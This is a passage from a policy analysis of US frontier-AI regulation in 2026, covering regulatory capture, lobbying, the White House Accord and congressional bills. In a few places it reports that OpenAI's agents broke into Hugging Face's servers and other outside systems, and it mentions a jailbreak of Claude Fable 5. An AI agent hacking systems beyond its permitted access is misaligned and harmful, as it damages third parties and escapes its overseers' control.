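How much the US can safely slow down depends on its lead. According to ABC News, Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That is hard to reconcile with "by a lot", but it still leaves room for modest measures. Even if Anthropic's delay set the whole US industry back by six weeks, it would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the actual setback will be only a few days. The group expects a 60- to 90-day wait to add two months, which would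 still use up only a sixth to a third of the lead.

Amodei's larger aim is to gain an extra year or two, which by his own figure would use up the whole lead or more. To achieve it, he needs export controls to hold China back considerably, or China to slow down as well.

However, a lead measured in months is only a rough guide. Chinese developers can learn from the models and research that US companies publish, so slower progress in the US might slow China somewhat too. If AI is speeding up research mainly in the US, the lead could grow. Theft could erase it in a day. Anthropic's six-week delay is partly meant to protect its weights from theft, so it could preserve more of the US lead than it uses up. Christiano makes a similar argument for pausing work on algorithms until companies can protect that work.

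Some critics think Amodei's plan relies too much on democratic countries. His June essay proposed that democracies coordinate their rules and share chips among themselves. In response, Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in rival countries, and that governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. He points to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspection system, which include rivals as well as allies.

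Ryan also gives a less encouraging example. In 2001, negotiations on inspections for the treaty banning biological weapons collapsed when the US rejected the draft after a decade of work. For AI, inspectors could count large groups of chips, much as they account for nuclear material, but a better training method may fit in a small file and be at least as hard to find as a secret biology experiment.

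Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, propose an agreement led by the US and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using existing, safe AI. Verification is central to the design because neither side trusts the other.

The US doesn't have to wait for such an agreement before it regulates its own companies. The AI Futures Project first described a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic rules, but in *How to pace the US frontier* it accepts that starting at home may be better. Domestic rules would let officials test inspection methods on companies they can already compel to cooperate. If those methods failed at Anthropic or OpenAI, they would be unlikely to work in a Chinese laboratory.

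## Do the calls serve the companies that make them?

Rules for American developers would also affect who can compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, thinks the rules are meant to do this. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the accusation on 30 November 2026, after Amodei outlined his proposed law.

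The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, for example by keeping out new competitors.

### Who can afford the tests?

VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks as calling tests and audits "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Fixed costs don't grow with a company's sales, and an outside audit takes roughly the same work whether the model earns billions or nothing.

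Suppose complying with a law costs any developer $20 million a year. The table shows what share of revenue that would take, first if the law covers everyone and then if it exempts companies earning less than $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Share if the law covers everyone | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |

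Without the exemption, Sacks is right. The smallest company would probably have to stop building such models or sell itself to a company that could pay. The largest would hardly notice the cost, since Anthropic took in $20 million about every four hours in the second quarter of 2026.

The exemption reverses the result for the smallest company, which now avoids a cost that its giant rival must pay. But the company with $600 million in revenue still pays a share of its revenue about 80 times as large as the giant's. The capture argument is therefore weak for start-ups and stronger for mid-sized companies trying to catch up. A law could help these mid-sized companies by basing fees on revenue, or the government could run the tests itself, as it would under OpenAI's June plan.

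The financial condition in Anthropic's June framework would similarly exempt a company with $50 million in revenue unless investors were funding a very large research budget.

In October, Sacks wrote that some ideas in a bill Anthropic had drafted "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But he expected the bill's threshold of 10^25 calculations to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the threshold.

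That gap is smaller for Anthropic's own models. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would protect more start-ups but also exempt most of those Claude models. Computation is now a poor way to distinguish frontier developers from others, so the financial condition matters more.

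### What about small custom models?

Sacks also thinks the rules could not work for "the long tail of small custom models proliferating in the enterprise". A hospital, for example, might train an existing model further on its own records. If each audit cost $1 million, a laboratory with one family of models might pay once, while 200 organisations with one custom model each would pay $200 million in total.

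Sacks has found a real drafting problem, but lawmakers can solve it. If the law counted the calculations used to train the original model, the hospital's version could pass 10^25 on its first day. Almost no custom model would pass that threshold if only the further training counted. The financial condition in Anthropic's proposal would also exempt a hospital that earned little from AI.

An exemption has a price, though. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially downloadable ones.

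Sacks's other objection is delay. Fortune (2026) reports that he called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and warned that the queues would handicap the US against China. Delay could hurt a start-up with six months' cash left more than an audit fee would. Fortune's columnist responds with Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and the article's headline says plenty of industries thrive despite safety rules.

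A thriving industry can still have very few companies. Amodei's favourite precedent is aircraft certification, and Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large passenger jets. Certification is only one reason, since designing a jet would cost billions even without it. Certification has also helped make flying very safe, so a rule can protect both the public and established companies.

### Should those who profit set the pace?

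In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei would revise them if they hindered the company. For example, a law requiring tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out would add costs mainly for its rivals.

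The columnist Timothy Carney goes further, arguing in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that large companies don't need to capture these rules because they originated them.

Karpf also asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thinks an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If Anthropic's funders paid the evaluators as much as Anthropic's staff, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

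This is a serious problem, and giving evaluators legal access to the company would not solve it. A public fund or a levy on all developers could pay them without letting any one company choose them, but the salaries AI companies offer would still tempt them. Rules could require evaluators to wait before joining a company they had assessed.

Karpf is less convincing when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei wants the government to be able to block both training and releases. However, Anthropic wrote the bill that Sacks criticised, which asked for weaker government powers than Amodei's later essay did. Whoever writes the first draft of a bill chooses the thresholds and definitions that others then debate. Karpf would rather the government used powers it already has. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency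 could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

### Are the warnings advertising?

When a company calls its model too dangerous to release, it also advertises how capable the model is. Karpf notes that anyone who already considers Amodei a huckster will read his essay as "more hucksterdom". The warnings and the sales pitch both assume that AI will be very capable. Anthropic's boast of a potential $30 trillion market would make sense only if AI could do a large part of the world's paid work, and an AI that capable could also do great harm.

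The theory explains some warnings better than others. Restricting Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability probably impressed customers. But businesses don't want to buy an agent that breaks into strangers' servers, and OpenAI's admission that its agents had done so led to a Senate inquiry. Jacob Coxon's claim that many executives tone down their fears in public also counts against the theory.

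A warning that brings a company publicity can still be true. Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack from its own records, and METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic, though it had to rely on Anthropic's data.

### What Anthropic stands to gain and lose

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Eleven days later, Amodei published his proposals for a law.

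Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was well above OpenAI's, and a law that slowed all AI companies equally could preserve that lead. The company is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a mission against profit, but they now also have to answer to public shareholders.

Under another part of Amodei's plan, the company with the best model would lose the most by not using it for research for 60 to 90 days, because weaker rivals could keep catching up. Amodei also wants to let states set stricter rules and to let companies be sued even if they obey the law. Someone who wanted only to shut out competitors would have little reason to ask for any of this.

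Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, but he gives no dollar figure. Outsiders can't easily estimate one, because nobody knows what customers would have paid for the models Anthropic held back. According to EconoTimes, the investment firm Wedbush expects Amodei's November essay to have little effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs in the near term. If so, the voluntary delays are weaker evidence of sacrifice than they seem, though the cost will rise the longer Anthropic keeps new models from general release.

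### What do the companies lobby for?

Companies that want a law have to lobby for it, so their spending alone can't show whether their calls for regulation are sincere. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, close to their usual levels. The figures are from a Financial Times report summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

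Lobbying spending rose again from July to September. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in those months, 61% more than a year before. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same period, the most of any large technology company.

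The disclosures list the subjects lobbyists worked on, but not what they asked for. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That fits Amodei's public requests, but a company that wanted weaker safety standards would list the same subject.

### Which candidates did their money support?

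Political donations are more revealing because the two main donor networks have different goals. Both networks work largely through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, supports lighter regulation. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A news story on Representative Ted Lieu's congressional website (2026) names the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the donors.

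Public First wants stricter rules than its rival. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic has given the non-profit $40 million in two equal gifts, the second in late July.

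The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and ran unsuccessfully for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries.

Anthropic's donations match its words fairly well. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network, and Anthropic stipulated that its own gifts could not go towards elections, according to Sledge. The condition is weaker than it seems, because gifts that cover a group's other expenses let it spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

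OpenAI's position is harder to reconcile because Brockman signed the November call for limits on superintelligence but also helped fund Leading the Future, the network that campaigns for lighter rules. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that he and his wife give in a personal capacity, so OpenAI is not the donor. He had donated by the end of 2025, before the July attack, and may have changed his mind since. New donations would be much stronger evidence against him than the old ones.

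Meta has been more consistent. It announced its own super PAC in September 2025 to support state candidates who favour AI development, and Zuckerberg still opposes a coordinated slowdown.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in political donations from OpenAI, Anthropic and four technology leaders, including Altman and Brockman. This total combines donations from two sides, which obscures the fact that they were partly fighting each other. The centre objects to such large sums whichever side they support, because ordinary voters can't compete with them.

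The election spending achieved less than its donors probably hoped. Molly White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after November's elections. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. Public First called this a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but voters had many other reasons to choose a candidate.

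### How have the companies changed their own safety policies?

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with a looser one. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it promised regular risk reports. TIME reported that Anthropic planned to consider a delay only if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told the magazine that stopping training while competitors continued would not help anyone.

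In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly revised its framework so that it could adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any adjustment and to make one only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic's revision is the most awkward fact for Amodei's case that his company can be trusted. Anthropic dropped a promise that already bound it, seven months before he asked for pacing and nine months before the flotation. The six-week delay in November partly makes up for this, but Anthropic chose the delay and can end it when it likes.

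The revision also fits the argument that companies need a common rule because none wants to accept limits that its rivals don't. If a company will weaken its promises when rivals haven't made similar ones, voluntary promises offer the public little protection. The revision is therefore a reason to doubt Anthropic's reliability, but also a reason to support the law it wants.

### Can a self-interested company propose a good rule?

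Whether a company is sincere in calling for a rule is a separate question from whether the rule is good, though people often treat them as one. In the 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, supported international limits on them. It also expected to sell the substitutes, but the limits still worked.

In March 2026, Sacks allowed that Anthropic might be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, as MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports, but he still considered its proposals too heavy-handed. If he is right about the harm they would do, that harm would be the same whatever Anthropic's motives.

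Evidence of sincerity has to come from what leaders do when it goes against their own interests, and from whether their position changes with the political mood. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, long before he had a company to protect. Anthropic's delays are also evidence that he is sincere, though its weaker safety policy casts some doubt on this. Altman's record is less reassuring because he reversed his position on licensing between 2023 and 2025.

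Lawmakers can't judge from any of that whether a 90-day wait is long enough or whether 10^25 is the right threshold. They also need to know what the tests cost, which developers the law would cover, and whether it would have caught the research model behind the July attack. A company's self-interest is still a good reason to check some clauses more closely. Anthropic would gain most from a threshold that burdens its mid-sized rivals, tests modelled on its own, and a broad right to redact what evaluators find, so lawmakers should not leave it to write those clauses.

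## How has the White House responded?

The Trump administration publicly opposed AI regulation, but by September 2026 it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back another. When Amodei and Altman asked for a slower pace of AI development that month, President Trump called the danger a hoax. Two weeks later, he and six companies signed a nonbinding safety accord.

### The executive order of June 2026

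Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025. He did not sign a comparable order until 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic revealed the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. He was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The Next Web reports that the draft proposed 90 days of government testing; the final order allows up to 30 days.

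The text of the order is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The review works as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
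3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners can then use the model to strengthen their own systems before attackers get hold of anything similar.

The order covers much less than Amodei wanted. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would qualify for review only if it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in federal policy from safety, such as alignment, towards security against outside threats. It also warns that a voluntary review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

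One clause of the order rules out using the review to create mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without basing it on an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

### How the government took two models offline

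On 10 June Amodei proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. Two days later, the government took roughly that action against Anthropic.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards that the company had released to the public on 9 June. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

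The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards. In the version Anthropic had seen, the user essentially asked Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists backed Anthropic in an open letter.

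In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the way Anthropic had responded to the problem. Relations were already bad. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. That history makes it hard to tell whether officials were acting on a danger or retaliating, especially since they did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

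Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because customers normally use these models over the internet and the export rules don't cover remote access.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company did not keep these commitments.

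### Why call this licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the administration's approach a de facto licensing system, meaning that it works like one although no law created it. Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts and faces a penalty for acting without permission.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides which standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. Developers that don't comply face the threat of export controls, which they all saw the government use in June.

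On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, but it knew about the recent order to Anthropic, its main rival.

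CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had also begun deciding which organisations could use new models early. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The denial accurately describes the law, and two cases barely amount to a system, but a developer planning its next release would be foolish to ignore them. Critics on the right agree with Conner about this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order really set up an involuntary licensing regime.

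The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but kept it secret. Ordinary licensing rules are public, so that a company knows what it has to do and can challenge a refusal. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticized the secrecy at the time, and on 9 September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. The administration was still refusing in early November, according to The Information.

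Conner says officials could abuse such a system. For example, they could secretly let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold up a company that competes with one the president's family had invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened, but secret rules would make it hard for outsiders to find out.

Conner does not object to the power itself, and accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. Conner proposes that Congress let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. In its June statement, Anthropic similarly asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

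### "The robots will not be taking over"

Trump first responded to Amodei's September essay on Sunday 13 September, the day after it appeared, when reporters asked him about it at his golf resort in Ireland. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

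Trump's posts the next day were much harsher. He called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

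Trump's main reason was that he thought any slowdown would waste the American lead over China. This is an argument against slowing down, but a weak one against much of what the companies had asked for. For example, OpenAI's proposal that developers notify the victims of their agents would do little to help China catch up.

He also argued that he already had enough power, because his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The June order shows how much a president can do without a new law. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order might even restrict a model that a company uses only internally. But officials can act only on dangers they know about, and in July even OpenAI took days to realise what its agents had done. A safeguard that depends on the president's judgement can also change with every election.

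Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His adviser Sacks expects the opposite, that the rules would protect Anthropic from competitors.

Sacks had already helped to shape the administration's policy. If the reports about May are correct, he delayed the executive order and perhaps shortened the review, but Trump signed a version of the order 12 days later. Basu writes that Sacks has blamed the alarm over AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. In September, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a "psyop" (a campaign of psychological manipulation) timed for the elections. Basu argues that Trump added his own grievances to this story, grouping AI fears with climate change and the Russia investigation as hoaxes.

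OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirmed that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Some campaigners probably timed their warnings for the elections, but that has no bearing on whether the attack happened.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after those posts, Trump met technology executives at the White House, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, not just AI that surpasses people. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk signed, along with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but Microsoft did not.

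Trump published the Accord on his social network, Truth Social. It consists of one page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of protection that companies should set up:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during training as well as deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
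2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent body also assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure that the company acts on them.

Had this design been in place before the July attack, an internal team or an auditor with the right access might have noticed that OpenAI was not using its monitors on the hacking tests. The board committee matters if managers ignore a warning. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

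Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the Accord's practices. Anthropic, for example, already planned to admit embedded evaluators. Companies that had fewer outside checks will probably have to change the most to follow the Accord.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It creates no new legal requirements, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. The Federal Trade Commission may be able to enforce it indirectly, because the agency can act against companies that deceive consumers and has done so when companies broke their published privacy promises. It could try the same against a company that falsely claimed to follow the Accord, though promises this general would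 be difficult to enforce.

### Deadlines for the companies

The Accord had no dates. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help lead it. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House then announced the following deadlines, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports:

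| Deadline | What each company should have by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | An outside auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | A published schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards of its own that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, a meeting at which independent directors check that it is keeping to the Accord |

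These dates are useful because outsiders will know within weeks whether the companies have hired auditors. But an auditor may arrive a month before there are any minimum standards to check, and the company will set those standards itself. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have four weeks to find qualified auditors, and there is no established pool of them. A company in a hurry could hire a firm that can audit accounts or computer security but can't tell whether an AI agent is misaligned.

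### How does the Accord compare with the requests?

Some of the requests below came after the Accord, including Amodei's detailed proposals for a law.

| Request | The Accord |
|---|---|
| Safety checks that include models used only inside a company (Amodei, OpenAI) | Internal controls during training and deployment |
| Embedded evaluators with lasting, employee-like access (Amodei, with Altman's support) | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no guaranteed level of access |
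| Tests by the government or by testers it has approved (Amodei, OpenAI) | None |
| Government power to block training, internal use or release (Amodei) | None |
| Prompt notice to organisations that a model has broken into (OpenAI) | Reports to a committee of the company's own board |
| Shared measures of AI's role in building AI (OpenAI), or a wait before a new model can help build its successor (Amodei) | None |
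| Limits on capability (Altman and Brockman) | None |
| Ways to verify a slowdown (laboratory employees) | None |
| Permission for competitors to coordinate on safety (Amodei) | Regular meetings to agree standards, without an exemption from competition law |
| Compulsory rules (Amodei, OpenAI) | Voluntary promises, with a mention of possible laws later |

The closest match is on unreleased models. The Accord applies during training, so it should cover a research model like the one behind most of the July attack.

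Nothing in the Accord requires anyone to slow down, so it does not meet the calls for slower development. This helps explain why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign it two weeks after arguing against a coordinated slowdown. Deutscher quotes the Accord's statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is very close to Zuckerberg's position. Amodei signed too, but told reporters it was only "a start".

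### A change of policy, or a way to avoid a law?

The Accord arguably changed the administration's policy. In mid-September Trump was dismissing the danger as a hoax. By the end of the month he was asking companies to make sure their models don't hack into other people's systems, and to let outsiders check. He then appointed a task force, which has set dates. The signatories also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving them legal force.

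The companies also signed knowing that the government had taken one company's best models off the market in June, so the Accord may not need a written penalty. If officials are willing to use export controls against a company that breaks its promises, the Accord could be more binding in practice than on paper. But that would extend the system Conner criticises, because the companies would be obeying an unwritten threat.

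The other reading is that the Accord gives Trump an answer to the safety concerns without a law. At the signing, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks, who opposes new rules, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu reads this as treating the job as done. The midterm elections were five weeks away. The legislation Trump asked Congress for that day would make "Super Intelligence" the official term for AI.

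The White House has also tried this before, under Biden, and Congress never made the voluntary promises of July 2023 compulsory.

The second reading fits the evidence better so far. The administration has not endorsed any of the bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, and its most forceful action against an AI company, in June, needed no new law. But both readings could prove right over a longer period. If auditors find serious problems and companies fail to fix them, Trump will have a harder time arguing that self-policing is enough. Under the Accord, though, the auditors report to the companies' boards, so the public may not hear about the problems until another agent gets out.

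## What have Congress and the US states done?

Only Congress can turn the Accord's promises into legal duties nationwide, but by 4 December 2026 it had passed no law on frontier AI. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, had passed laws on safety plans, transparency and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The bills now before Congress are much stricter than those state laws, and stricter than anything Congress was considering in the summer.

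### How did lawmakers receive the September calls?

Republican leaders mostly followed the president. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), published three days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, reports that Vice President Vance was cautious and that House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. The Speaker has most of the control over which bills the House votes on. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

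Democrats wanted Congress to do more. House Democrats met privately on 15 September to discuss AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, arranged for experts to brief senators the next day. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia called for sweeping action while campaigning for re-election. Democratic Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

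Some Republicans broke with their leaders. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation into OpenAI in early September over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He could examine the company's safeguards, which METR's investigation did not cover. Senate committees can demand documents that a company would rather keep private. But an investigation can't impose new safety rules, and Congress has often investigated technology companies without then regulating them.

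### Why did earlier federal efforts lapse?

President Biden asked Congress for AI legislation after his 2023 executive order. In 2024 a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but little came of it. A bipartisan bill to protect children online has also stalled repeatedly. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told the Associated Press. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, pointed to Congress's trouble passing a budget and asked whether anyone thought it would act on AI.

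This general paralysis is only part of the explanation. Much of the effort in 2025 went into stopping states from regulating AI, before Congress had any rules to replace theirs. Because Senate procedure could have blocked the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, the Commerce Committee rewrote it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate still voted it down. Republicans tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't cancel a state law by order.

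In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried to combine federal safety rules with broad preemption of state laws in a nearly 300-page draft, the Great American AI Act. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, judged it the best federal framework yet proposed, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that it would do more harm than good as written because it would preempt so many state laws.

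A smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, this version would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its release. It would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, while mostly leaving states to regulate how people use AI.

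In the Senate, the majority leader, John Thune, and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, held separate negotiations with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their September draft included a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The draft would also have overridden state laws. Some safety groups and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

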